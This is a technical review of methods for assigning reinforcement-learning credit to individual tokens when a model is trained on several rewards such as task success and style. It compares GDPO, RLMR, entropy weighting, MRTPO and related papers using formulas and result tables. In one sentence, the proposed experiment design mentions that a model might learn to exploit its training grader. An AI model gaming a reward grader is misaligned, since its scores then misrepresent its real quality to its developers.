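*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. It reports that four attempts to use GDPO or a variant failed to beat the existing method, and attributes this to a diluted correctness signal. But one of these runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four attempts are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

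Both controlled tests used brevity as the second reward, which a model can earn without attempting the task. A high score for clear or elegant writing might be harder to earn that way. If the second reward is given only for correct responses, the policy also learns nothing about style from prompts where every response is wrong.

### Mixed rewards for creative writing

*RLMR*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is the study that comes closest to combining style with task success. They trained models on creative writing with two rewards. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scored the quality of the writing, and a language model passed a response only if it met every constraint in the prompt, such as a 15-word limit on an advertising slogan.

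RLMR (Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards) keeps the quality score of every response that passes and subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from every response that fails. It chooses the penalty separately for each group, so that every failing response gets a negative advantage:

$$\delta=\frac{n\,r_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, $k$ is the number that fail the check, $r_i$ is the quality score of response $i$, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the failures. The margin $\gamma$ sets how far below the group's new average the highest-scoring failure must fall. Suppose three responses score 8, 8 and 3, the second fails the check, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3. Their average is 5, so only the first response has a positive advantage.

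In the earlier example, with task success as the check and a margin of 0.5, RLMR gives A +1.44, B and C −0.29, and D −0.87. It penalises all three wrong answers, but the stylish ones less, so the policy can still learn something about style from failures. It can't do this when style counts only after a success. However, RLMR discards the prompt if every response fails the check.

Liao and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B using three benchmarks. WritingBench measures writing quality on a 10-point scale, and the other two measure how well a model follows instructions.

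| Training reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without prompt filtering | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on either reward alone harmed the other ability. With the quality reward alone, responses also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which made it harder to meet length limits. RLMR improved both abilities and beat the simple average on all three benchmarks. But much of its lead in writing quality came from filtering out prompts whose responses all scored very high, all scored very low or all failed the check. Without this filtering, RLMR beat the simple average by only 0.21 points on WritingBench, but by 3 to 4 points on the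 other two benchmarks.

Human evaluators comparing responses to 200 prompts preferred RLMR to training on quality alone in 45.5 percent of cases, and to the simple average in 33.5 percent. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75 percent, which would follow from the 45.5 percent result if all the other comparisons were ties and each tie counted as half a win.

The two rewards correspond only roughly to style and task success, because the quality score covers originality and emotional depth as well as style, and the constraints include format and length, which are aspects of style here. The penalty applies to the whole response, so if an otherwise excellent slogan has 16 words instead of 15, RLMR makes all 16 less probable.

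## Entropy weighting when task success and style are rewarded together

Zhai and colleagues point out that entropy weighting methods reweight a response's combined advantage rather than weighting each reward separately. Entropy depends only on the policy and the text so far, so a token has the same weight for task success as for style.

### One weight for two rewards

Let $A_{\text{task}}$ and $A_{\text{style}}$ be the two parts of a response's advantage under GDPO, before the final rescaling. With a token weight $w_t$, the advantage at token $t$ is

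$$w_t\,(A_{\text{task}}+A_{\text{style}}).$$

The entropy weight multiplies the task and style parts equally, so their balance is the same at every token. Because the weight is never negative, it can't reverse the sign of their sum. In the four-response example, response A is correct but plain. Its task part is +1.50 and its style part is −0.87, for a total of +0.63, so the update raises the probability of every token with a positive weight, including those responsible for the low style reward.

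Suppose that one token in response A determined its success, another caused it to miss the style reward, and a third was routine. The table uses hypothetical weights, and its last column shows what each token would get if each reward component affected only the tokens that determined it.

| Token in response A | Weight | Shared weight | Separate credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided task success | 2 | +1.26 | +1.50 |
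| Lost the style reward | 2 | +1.26 | −0.87 |
| Routine | 0.2 | +0.13 | 0 |

The policy was uncertain at the second token, so the weight doubles an update in the wrong direction. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the best non-negative weight, which is zero wherever a token's credit and the response's advantage have opposite signs on average. This never happens with a single right-or-wrong reward, because the average credit at a position is never negative in correct responses and never positive in incorrect ones. With two rewards it can happen, as it does at the second token here. Even the best shared weight would help only a little, because it would leave that token alone and no shared weight could penalise it.

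Response B, which is wrong but stylish, has the opposite problem. Its total is +0.37, so its mistake becomes more probable, and more so if the policy was uncertain when it made the mistake.

Over many responses, most of these errors cancel, as they do under uniform credit. If a choice of wording doesn't affect task success, responses with either wording succeed equally often, so the task part of the advantage has the same average for both. An entropy-based weight doesn't change this.

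A shared weight can also change how much each reward component counts, and this effect doesn't cancel. In the finer measurement by Zhao and colleagues, the top 20 percent of positions by entropy held 62 percent of the forking value for correctness in correct responses. If those positions held only 40 percent of the forking value for style, training on them alone would keep roughly 62 percent of the task signal and 40 percent of the style signal, much as if the developers had weighted the task reward about 1.5 times as heavily. The 40 percent is hypothetical, and the real figure could be above 62 percent.

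### Where style credit lies

The limit on forking value applies to style as well as task success, so style can depend on many tokens only if the policy has a real choice at many positions. Entropy weighting therefore does not necessarily favour task success, even if the task depends on a few uncertain tokens and style depends on many.

For example, a style score that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25. If 200 positions shared that variance equally, each would have a forking value of 0.00125, and the token sampled there would typically change the expected score by 0.035. Many of these positions could have high entropy. Choices between interchangeable wordings can have high entropy without affecting correctness, but a style grader may reward exactly those choices. An entropy weight could therefore strengthen the style signal as easily as the task signal.

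The premise also fails for some common format requirements, such as a required tag, because a single token can decide whether the tag appears. Suppose the policy omits the tag in 2 percent of responses and always writes the same other word in its place. The entropy at that position is 0.098 nats, below the 20 percent mask's threshold of 0.672 nats. Yet the position accounts for all the variance in the format score, which is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The mask would stop training this choice once the omission rate fell below about 40 percent.

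Which tokens earn credit for style depends on both the policy and the grader. If a reply to a complaint opens with "I'm sorry to hear that", the policy may be almost certain to stay polite, so the first word or two could carry most of the credit for politeness, even though a grader would see it in every sentence. If the grader gives a low score for any curt remark, each new sentence carries its own small risk, and the credit is spread more widely.

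With a word limit, one token can raise one reward and lower the other. If the policy writes "wait" while solving a math problem, it may find an error, but the extra checking may also take it past the limit. That token has positive credit for the task and negative credit for length. A shared weight suits this case because the token affects both rewards, and the sum of its two credits measures the trade-off.

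Choosing a tool is part of the task, but the policy may have made that choice in its reasoning, as with the moves in Sokoban. In that case, the verifier checks the tool's name, although most of the credit belongs to the earlier reasoning tokens.

### Giving more weight to low-entropy tokens

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResT* that structured, low-entropy tokens in tool calls, such as tool names and parameters, largely determine the reward, so they give these tokens more weight rather than less. Their reward combines a format score with a correctness score for the tool name, parameter names and parameter values.

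Their derivation concerns noise in the update. The squared size of a token's gradient, measured at the logits, is on average equal to the fork probability, so uncertain tokens contribute more variance. Lin and colleagues minimise an upper limit on the total variance while keeping the sum of the weights fixed. In a simplified form, the resulting weight is

$$w_t\propto\frac{1}{H_{\text{avg}}},$$

where $H_{\text{avg}}$ is the average entropy of the region that contains the token. The regions are format tags, tool names, parameters and reasoning.

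Fork probability is also a factor of forking value, so the tokens that add the most noise can also receive the most credit. Weighting tokens only to minimise variance favours those where the policy has almost no choice, and therefore little to learn. Lin and colleagues say their weights leave the update unbiased, but unequal weights generally change the average update as well as its variance.

In the full method, entropy sets only the initial weights. Tool names keep the maximum weight throughout training, while a fixed schedule lowers the weight of format tags and raises the weights of parameters and reasoning. Lin and colleagues tested the method on two tool-use benchmarks, API-Bank and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). On API-Bank, they also tested a version without the schedule, in which each region's weight stayed constant.

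| Model | BFCL, before training | BFCL, GRPO | BFCL, ResT | API-Bank, GRPO | API-Bank, constant weights | API-Bank, ResT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 63.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.0% | 41.6% | 50.4% | 65.3% | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0% | 36.0% | 40.1% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 70.7% |

ResT beat GRPO in every comparison here. Its largest lead was 8.8 points on BFCL with the 4-billion-parameter model, which GRPO had made worse than it was before training. Training with the constant weights scored below GRPO for two of the three models, so inverse-entropy weights alone do not explain ResT's gains.

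No test replaces ResT's weights with uniform ones while keeping everything else the same. ResT also multiplies the whole reward by a factor that shrinks during training. Under the published formula, this factor should make almost no difference, because it is the same for every response in a group, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Yet removing it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's API-Bank score from 70.7 to 64.2 percent. Either the code differs from the formula, or differences of several points can arise by chance.

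Lin and colleagues report total reward during training and accuracy on the benchmarks. They do not report format and correctness separately, so their results can't show whether the weights improved one component while worsening the other.

### Tests that vary only the entropy weight

In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with four rewards. A response could earn 4 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for correct formatting, 1 for marking the solution with a tag and 1 for showing its calculation steps, so presentation accounted for almost half of the maximum 7.5 points.

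Their method, AH-GRPO (Adaptive-Horizon GRPO), reduces a token's weight according to all the uncertainty up to that point:

$$w_t=\exp\!\Big(-\alpha\sum_{u=1}^{t}\frac{H_u}{\ln N}\Big).$$

Here $N$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. With a positive $\alpha$, the weight can only fall as the response continues, so a token's position matters as much as its own entropy. At one early step in training, responses averaged 243 tokens and the ratio $H_u/\ln N$ averaged 0.029. With $\alpha=0.5$, the last token of such a response would have a weight of about 0.03. The answer and its tags, which several of the rewards depend on, come at the end and so get the least weight.

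A second version, SA-AH-GRPO, applies the discount only to responses with a negative advantage. With mixed rewards, such a response may still be correct. For example, if every response in a group has the right answer but one shows no calculation steps, that one gets a negative advantage. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which bases its token weights on the probabilities of the policy's two most likely tokens, warns of the same problem with a reward that combines correctness with a length penalty.

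Chawla and colleagues varied only the weight $\alpha$. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 test problems after 150 training steps.

| Weighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform ($\alpha=0$) | 66.0% |
| AH-GRPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | 64.0% |
| AH-GRPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | 65.0% |
| AH-GRPO, $\alpha=-0.25$ (weights rise with uncertainty) | 63.4% |
| SA-AH-GRPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | 67.0% |

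Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, and all runs used the same random seed, so the test shows no clear effect in either direction. The selective version reached 68.6 percent after 30 more steps, but the other versions did not train that long. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO and the selective version both finished at 84.6 percent, the model's measured accuracy before training.

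Chawla and colleagues put more emphasis on stability. They report that the selective version reduced the variance of the 3-billion-parameter model's training reward to 28 percent of GRPO's. However, in their results, GRPO and AH-GRPO each have exactly the same variance at both model sizes, which suggests a copying error. They also report only accuracy and total reward, so the separate effects on formatting, the solution tag and calculation steps are unknown.

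In a more detailed test, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to predict the statutes, charge and sentence in Chinese criminal cases. The models had to write their reasoning in four parts, covering the facts, statutes, charge and sentence. Legal accuracy, including a format check, made up 75 percent of the reward, consistency between the four parts made up 18.75 percent, and writing all four at sufficient length made up 6.25 percent.

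Their method, Juris Policy Optimization (JPO), computes an importance score $\lambda_t$ for each token and turns it into a weight:

$$\lambda_t=\frac12\,\frac{H_t}{\max_u H_u}+\frac12\,L_t,\qquad w_t=1+0.6\,\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\lambda_t-\bar\lambda).$$

$L_t$ is a consistency score for the part of the reasoning that contains the token, and $\bar\lambda$ is the average importance in the response. For instance, tokens in the statutes part get a higher $L_t$ if the facts support the chosen statutes. The weight lies between 0.4 and 1.6, so it can't reverse the sign of the advantage. A token with above-average importance gets more credit in a successful response and a smaller penalty in a failed one.

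Kang and colleagues tested the two halves of the importance score separately with Qwen2.5-3B. They measured accuracy on statutes and charges with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Basis of the token weight | Statutes (F1) | Charges (F1) | Sentence score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.911 | 0.519 | 0.768 |
| Entropy only | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.523 | 0.769 |
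| Legal consistency only | 0.924 | 0.914 | 0.525 | 0.771 |
| Both | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 | 0.791 |

This test measures most of the components separately, including entropy. Entropy alone improved each measure by at most 0.004. The combination improved every measure by more than the sum of the two separate gains, but Kang and colleagues don't report repeat runs that would show whether this result is reliable.

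More precise information about the legal reasoning helped more than entropy did. When a separate model scored how well the case supported each token, the sentence score rose to 0.544, but training took 2.6 times as long as with entropy alone. When Kang and colleagues added entropy weighting to a run that rewarded only the legal outcome, the sentence score rose by 0.012, three times the gain from entropy under the full reward. However, the two tests used different set-ups, and both gains are small.

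### Effects on format and writing quality

JPO's reward for including all four parts of the reasoning is its closest component to a style reward. With JPO's token weights, the share of responses that included all four rose from 96.1 to 96.7 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 94.3 to 95.7 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. The weights combine entropy and legal consistency, and Kang and colleagues don't report this measure for entropy alone, so these small gains can't be attributed to entropy specifically. The requirement is also mostly structural, so the result is weak evidence about tone or readability.

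In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied writing quality more directly by training a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories. A reward model compares each story with a reference story from the same group. The story gets +1 if the reward model ranks it above the reference and −1 otherwise, and the reference gets 0.

The method weights whole stories, so all tokens in a story still have the same advantage. A story counts as uncertain if its entropy is above the batch's median and confident otherwise.

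| Story | Multiplier on its reward |
|---|---|
| Preferred, uncertain | 1.5 |
| Preferred, confident | 0.5 |
| Not preferred, uncertain | 1.0 |
| Not preferred, confident | 1.5 |

The algorithm applies the multipliers before it subtracts the group's mean, so they can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose the reward model prefers four stories to the reference. The two uncertain stories get a reward of 1.5 each, the two confident ones get 0.5 each, and the reference gets 0, for a mean of 0.8. The confident stories then have an advantage of −0.3, although the reward model preferred them to the reference. With equal weights, all four would have had an advantage of +0.2.

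Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to one trained with equal weights in 58.9 percent of comparisons. Both models used the same reward model and algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of weighting whole stories by entropy, but it provides no evidence about token weights.

It also can't separate style from task success, because the reward model combines coherence, originality, emotional engagement and adherence to the outline into one preference. Li and colleagues collected separate human ratings for coherence, creativity and engagement but did not publish them, so the preferred stories may have been better written, more faithful to the outline, or both.

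### An experiment that would isolate the effect on style

None of these studies isolates the effect of an entropy-based token weight on a style reward such as tone or readability. A suitable experiment could train a model to write short programs, with tests for task success and a fixed grader for readability. It would compare four ways of assigning credit:

1. Give every token the same weight.
2. Multiply the combined advantage by an entropy-based weight.
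3. Use the same set of weights as in the second version, but shuffle them among the tokens of each response.
4. Apply the entropy-based weight only to the task part of the advantage, and give the style part uniform credit.

The shuffled version would show whether it matters which tokens get the larger weights, and the fourth would show whether sharing the weight harms style. Researchers would need several runs of each version, because Zhao and colleagues found large differences between runs even with a single reward. They should also report test results and readability separately. People or a second grader should assess readability, since the model might learn to exploit the grader used in training.

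Each version should also run with several weights on the style reward. An entropy weight can change the balance between the reward components, so readability might improve only because style counted for more. Comparing readability at the same rate of task success would separate this effect from better credit assignment.

A second part of the experiment could use the branching method of Zhao and colleagues to measure which token positions deserve credit. Running the tests and the readability grader on the same completions would give a forking value for each reward component at every sampled position. If the grader needs little compute, most of the compute would go to generating the completions, which both measurements share.

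The completions could also show whether choices that help one component help or harm the other. A shared weight could work well if both components depend on mostly the same positions, while separate weights would be more useful if they depend on different ones. If the same choice helps one component and harms the other, as with "wait" under a word limit, dividing the tokens between the components would not remove the conflict.

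## Giving each reward its own tokens

An algorithm can weight the task and style parts of the advantage separately at each token before adding them. In the four-response example, response A is correct but plain, with a task part of +1.50 and a style part of −0.87. Response B is wrong but stylish, with a task part of −0.50 and a style part of +0.87. Suppose half the tokens in each response have a task weight of 1.5 and a style weight of 0.5, and the other half have the reverse.

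| Tokens | Task weight | Style weight | Advantage in A | Advantage in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.82 | −0.32 |
| Second half | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.55 | +1.05 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | +0.63 | +0.37 |

Each response keeps the average advantage it had under GDPO, but the advantages of its tokens can now differ in sign. If the first half of A made the answer correct and the second half made it plain, the update makes the first half more likely and the second half less likely. In B, the update makes the mistake less likely, which uniform credit would have reinforced.

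Separate weights also help when components cancel. A correct but plain answer with components of +0.87 and −0.87 contributes nothing to GDPO's update because they sum to zero. With the weights in the table, one half of the answer gets +0.87 and the other gets −0.87, so both halves contribute.

Over many responses, the main benefit of separate weights is less noise. If a token affects only task success, the style part of its advantage averages out whatever its style weight. But with a task weight of 1.5 and a style weight of 0.5, the task signal at that token is three times as large relative to the style noise as it is under uniform credit. Reversing the weights would make it a third as large. Separate weights should therefore speed up learning if the algorithm correctly identifies which tokens affect which reward.

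### Replaying a response with a verifier's information

In October 2026, Zhai and colleagues published Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO), which uses the policy itself to find these tokens. Many verifiers check a response against a short text, such as a reference answer or an instruction. If adding that text to the policy's context changes the policy's prediction at some position, MRTPO treats the token there as relevant to that verifier's reward.

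One test of MRTPO was text-to-SQL, in which the model answers a question by writing a database query. The model earns separate rewards for using the required format, writing a query that runs without an error, and getting the right result. MRTPO writes a block of text for each verifier. One block describes the format, another quotes the database's error message if the query failed, and the third gives the reference query.

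To find the tokens relevant to one reward, MRTPO builds two prompts. The first contains the original question and every block, and the second leaves out that reward's block. The policy processes the finished response after each prompt, without generating anything new, and MRTPO compares its next-token predictions at every position. Both prompts include the other blocks, so the comparison mostly reflects the missing block's content rather than the effect of adding text to a bare prompt.

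Let $p_t^{\text{all}}$ be the next-token distribution at position $t$ with every block, and $p_t^{\setminus k}$ the distribution without the block for reward $k$. The relevance of the position to that reward is

$$q_{k,t}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}}\,\|\,p_t^{\setminus k}\big)}{\ln 2}},$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The result, called the replay distance, is 0 if the block makes no difference and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common.

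The replay distance can distinguish between choices that have the same entropy. In the three-choice example, suppose the reference answer raises the probability of the good method from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the two synonyms equally likely. The choice of method and the choice of synonym both have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the choice of method has a replay distance of 0.38 and the choice of synonym has a replay distance of 0.

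MRTPO turns the distances into weights by comparing each one with the response's average, $\bar q_k$:

$$w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

The constant $\beta$ is the share of the advantage that depends on relevance, and Zhai and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their main experiments. At this setting, a token's weight is 1 if its distance is average, 3 if its distance is five times the average, and 0.5 if its distance is zero. The weights average 1 over the response. The weights in the opening example would arise if half the tokens had twice the average distance and the other half had a distance of zero.

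The last step multiplies each reward's advantage by its own weights and adds the results at each token:

$$S_t=\sum_k A_k\,w_{k,t}.$$

MRTPO then rescales these sums across the batch, as GDPO does. It raises $\beta$ from zero over the first ten training steps. It also limits the credit it moves so that the root mean square of the moved part over the batch is no larger than that of the uniform part.

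In one SQL response, the model queried a table called "telefone", but the table's name was "phone". The replay put the penalties for the failed query and the wrong result mainly on "telefone" and the selected columns. It put the credit for correct formatting on the format tags.

Replay can also find a frequent mistake that the policy makes confidently. If the policy writes the wrong year 95 percent of the time, the entropy there is 0.20 nats, well below the 20 percent mask's threshold. But if the reference answer makes the right year certain, the replay distance is 0.92. Replay is much worse at finding rare slips. At the digit that the policy miscopies once in 1,000 attempts, the reference answer barely changes the prediction, so the distance is only 0.02. The distance compares whole distributions, so it is no larger when the policy samples an unlikely token.

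### Tests of MRTPO

Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GRPO and GDPO on instruction following, tool calling and SQL. In the instruction-following task, each prompt had 5 to 13 constraints, such as ending with a given phrase, and each constraint had its own reward. The tool-calling task had one reward for the format and another for the correct call. The scores below are averages over three training runs for SQL and five for the other tasks. The tool-calling scores come from the "Live" category of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

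| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.8 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.6 |

MRTPO had the highest score in every row, but most of its gains over GDPO are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest gain is 1.6 points for the larger SQL model, where both methods had standard deviations below 0.3 points. For the smaller SQL model, GDPO's standard deviation of 1.7 points was larger than the gain.

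Combining MRTPO with SAW, which reweights whole reward components during training, gave the best average for both SQL models, at 69.0 and 73.4. Zhai and colleagues also tested a method that trains the policy to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a full reference solution. That method scored 59.0 and 71.5, so for these models, using the extra information to direct the reward worked better than imitating the predictions it produced.

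Zhai and colleagues conclude that the gain grows with the number of rewards, because uniform credit then gives each token more credit from unrelated rewards. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, a test with constraints that the models had not seen in training. But the average gains over all the instruction-following tests were 1.2 and 0.7 points, smaller than the 1.3 and 1.6 for SQL, which had only three rewards. On another instruction-following test, MulDimIF, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points lower with MRTPO than with GDPO. The tasks also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of rewards.

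The evidence for faster learning is stronger. After ten steps of tool-call training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required format in 97 percent of test cases with MRTPO, compared with 2 percent with GDPO and 4 percent with GRPO. The format verifier checks only a few tags, so uniform credit spreads most of the format reward over other tokens. With MRTPO, the larger SQL model passed GDPO's final accuracy after 60 of 100 steps. In tool calling, though, GDPO and GRPO eventually learned the format too, and MRTPO's final accuracy was only slightly higher.

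### Better weights or separate weights

Two further tests with the larger SQL model help explain the gain. One shuffled MRTPO's weights among the tokens of each response. The other, joint replay, removed all the blocks at once and weighted the combined advantage by the resulting distances, so every reward had the same token weights.

| Token weights | Average SQL accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform (GDPO) | 71.6% |
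| MRTPO's weights, shuffled | 71.0% |
| One set of weights for all rewards | 72.6% |
| Separate weights for each reward (MRTPO) | 73.2% |

Shuffling the weights removed the whole gain, so unequal weights alone did not help. A single set of weights in the right places gained 1.0 point over GDPO, and separate weights for each reward added another 0.6. More than half of the improvement therefore came from finding the important tokens rather than from giving each reward its own. The 0.6 points are less certain, because Zhai and colleagues don't report how much the joint-replay runs varied. They did not test entropy weights, so the results can't show whether replay finds better tokens than entropy does.

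The strength of the weighting, $\beta$, mattered less. Values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave SQL averages between 72.8 and 73.6 in single runs. In instruction following, 0.5 gave the highest average.

### Where the replay distances fall

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether replay finds the text that each verifier checks. They replayed 192 responses from each of two models, removing one constraint at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. A ratio of 1 means the checked text has only its proportional share of the distance.

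| Constraint | Share of tokens that the verifier reads | Share of replay distance there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | 4.4% | 39.6% | 9.1 |
| Title | 3.2% | 24.5% | 7.6 |
| Quotation marks | 1.1% | 12.3% | 11.1 |
| Opening phrase | 3.8% | 13.9% | 3.7 |
| Keyword | 2.7% | 8.6% | 3.2 |
| Postscript | 14.2% | 34.3% | 2.4 |
| Bullet points | 86.3% | 89.4% | 1.0 |
| All satisfied constraints | 10.1% | 27.6% | 2.7 |
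| All violated constraints | 9.5% | 17.7% | 1.9 |

All rows except the last cover constraints that the responses satisfied. Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern, with a ratio of 10.4 for closing phrases and 1.5 for bullet points.

Even for a closing phrase, most of the reward's credit still goes to other tokens. Half of the advantage remains uniform, so the phrase receives about 22 percent of the credit for that constraint (half of 4.4 percent plus half of 39.6 percent), compared with 4.4 percent under GDPO.

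When a response violates a constraint, the relevant text may be missing. When a response should have been enclosed in quotation marks but wasn't, the replay distance moved to the first token, where the opening mark should have been. Penalizing that token makes the model less likely to start without a quotation mark.

However, the text that a verifier reads does not always deserve the credit. In tool calling, the distance for the correctness reward was mostly in the reasoning that led to the call. Function names and punctuation in the call received only about a fifth of their proportional share. This is plausible if the model has already chosen the function in its reasoning. Zhai and colleagues did not sample continuations to test this, so the table shows how well replay finds the text that the verifier reads, not how well it measures credit.

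MRTPO needs no second model. It skips the replay when all responses in a group have the same score on a reward, because that reward's advantage is then zero. As a result, it replays only 12 to 21 percent of response-reward pairs, and each training step takes 10 to 20 percent longer than with GDPO.

### When extra information changes only the wording

A reference answer may also change the predicted wording without changing the content. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* reports that giving a model information about the outcome often changes token probabilities most where the wording is interchangeable. The changes also don't reliably show whether to encourage a token. The paper's method therefore gives less credit to the tokens whose probabilities change most, which is the opposite of MRTPO's rule. It beats GRPO on mathematics benchmarks.

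The two results don't directly contradict each other. A mathematical solution can use many phrasings, so a reference answer can change the wording throughout. An SQL query has far fewer interchangeable forms, and the names of tables and columns usually matter. MRTPO also uses the reward to set the sign of each update and the replay only to set the update's size. Still, its success on SQL may not carry over to tasks where the model has more freedom in wording.

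*CriPO* (2026) reports that a similar comparison on medical answers finds several kinds of tokens, including formatting, connecting words, medical facts, numbers, answer-option labels and grammatical function words. The paper considers function words less useful because they carry little meaning alone. Some of these surface tokens may be the right ones for a style reward, since scores for readability or formality depend partly on connecting words and phrasing.

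### One replay for all criteria

*CoRT*, published in July 2026, uses replay for models trained against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. It scores the same response again without the rubric and uses the changes in score to weight the response's tokens. Like MRTPO, it needs no extra scoring model, but it removes the entire rubric at once and applies one set of weights to the combined advantage.

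Zhai and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested CoRT on instruction following. It scored 60.8 with Qwen3-4B and 56.4 with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below GRPO and GDPO in both cases, although the differences are within the variation between runs. Joint replay, which also uses a single set of weights, did help with SQL. CoRT may not have helped with instruction following because removing 5 to 13 constraints at once changes predictions throughout a response, so the weights do little to show which tokens matter for any one constraint.

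*Using Experience Twice* (2026) applies paired replay to agents. The current policy compares several attempts at the same task and writes sets of criteria, and the method selects one set. It then replays each turn of an attempt with and without that set and adds a correction based on the difference to each token's GRPO advantage. The criteria enter the prompt together, so this method doesn't give each criterion its own tokens either.

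### Training a model to find the tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a second model, called a relevance discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to each constraint, on a scale from 0 to 1. A large language model created the training data by marking the passages relevant to a given constraint in 62,714 examples. Some of these examples were responses that another model had edited slightly to break one constraint, which helps the discriminator learn what a violation looks like.

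The method multiplies the relevance by +1 if the response meets the constraint and by −1 if it doesn't. It standardizes the results within the response, averages them over all constraints, and adds half of that average to the ordinary advantage:

$$A_t=A_{\text{response}}+0.5\,A_{\text{token},t}.$$

Suppose the only constraint is a closing phrase that makes up 5 percent of the tokens. If those tokens have a relevance of 1 and the rest have 0, satisfying the constraint adds 2.18 to the advantage of each token in the phrase and subtracts 0.11 from every other token. In MRTPO, a satisfied constraint never lowers a token's advantage below zero, because every weight is positive.

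The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that required a response to meet every constraint. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint.

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 83.0% | 33.0% | 74.3% | 47.3% |
| Random | 70.4% | 33.0% | 61.8% | 46.5% |
| Discriminator with simpler annotation | 85.0% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 46.2% |
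| Discriminator with full annotation | 85.2% | 34.7% | 76.8% | 47.5% |

The trained discriminator beat uniform credit on all four tests. The simpler version, trained on annotations that listed the most relevant passages without first classifying the constraint, did worse than uniform credit on two tests, so the quality of the annotations matters.

Random weights lowered two of the scores by more than 12 points, whereas shuffling MRTPO's weights lowered performance by only about half a point compared with GDPO. The results probably differ because *Rubrics to Tokens* adds standardized scores to the advantage, so random scores can reverse the sign of any token's credit. In MRTPO, even a badly placed weight keeps the sign of each reward's advantage. The random test therefore shows how much harm misplaced credit can do in *Rubrics to Tokens*, but it exaggerates how much accurate placement improves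 on uniform credit.

Running the discriminator added 8.5 percent to the GPU time of the reinforcement learning run. That figure excludes annotating the examples and training the discriminator.

### Rewards for fixed parts of a response

Some tasks divide a response into parts in advance. *EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a speech model to reply with empathy. The model describes the speaker's emotion, then infers what they need, chooses a way to support them and replies. Each of these four parts has its own reward, and GRPO's formula turns that reward into an advantage for that part's tokens only.

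With separate advantages, the average score on a ten-point scale rose from 8.15 to 8.23 for recognizing emotions, from 8.15 to 8.43 for reasoning, and from 9.18 to 9.26 for the reply. These gains are small, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeat runs. Consistency between the parts improved more. Correct recognition led to correct reasoning 71 percent of the time, up from 58 percent without separate advantages.

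A fixed division can still misplace credit. If the model misreads the speaker's emotion, EchoChat withholds the rewards for the tokens in the next two parts because they rest on a false premise, even though the mistake came earlier. The description of the emotion also gets no credit for helping the model write a good reply.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem when training a model to answer questions about images. A language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether the answer names the right value from a chart, and identifies the sentence that supports each judgement. The advantage for each criterion applies to every token from the beginning of the answer to the end of the sentence identified for that criterion.

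When a judgement depends only on one supporting sentence, its advantage applies to that sentence and the text before it. Earlier text is included because it may have affected the judgement. Later text can't have affected it, so leaving it out removes noise without losing any signal. If the judge's supporting sentence can't be matched to the answer, the advantage applies to the whole answer.

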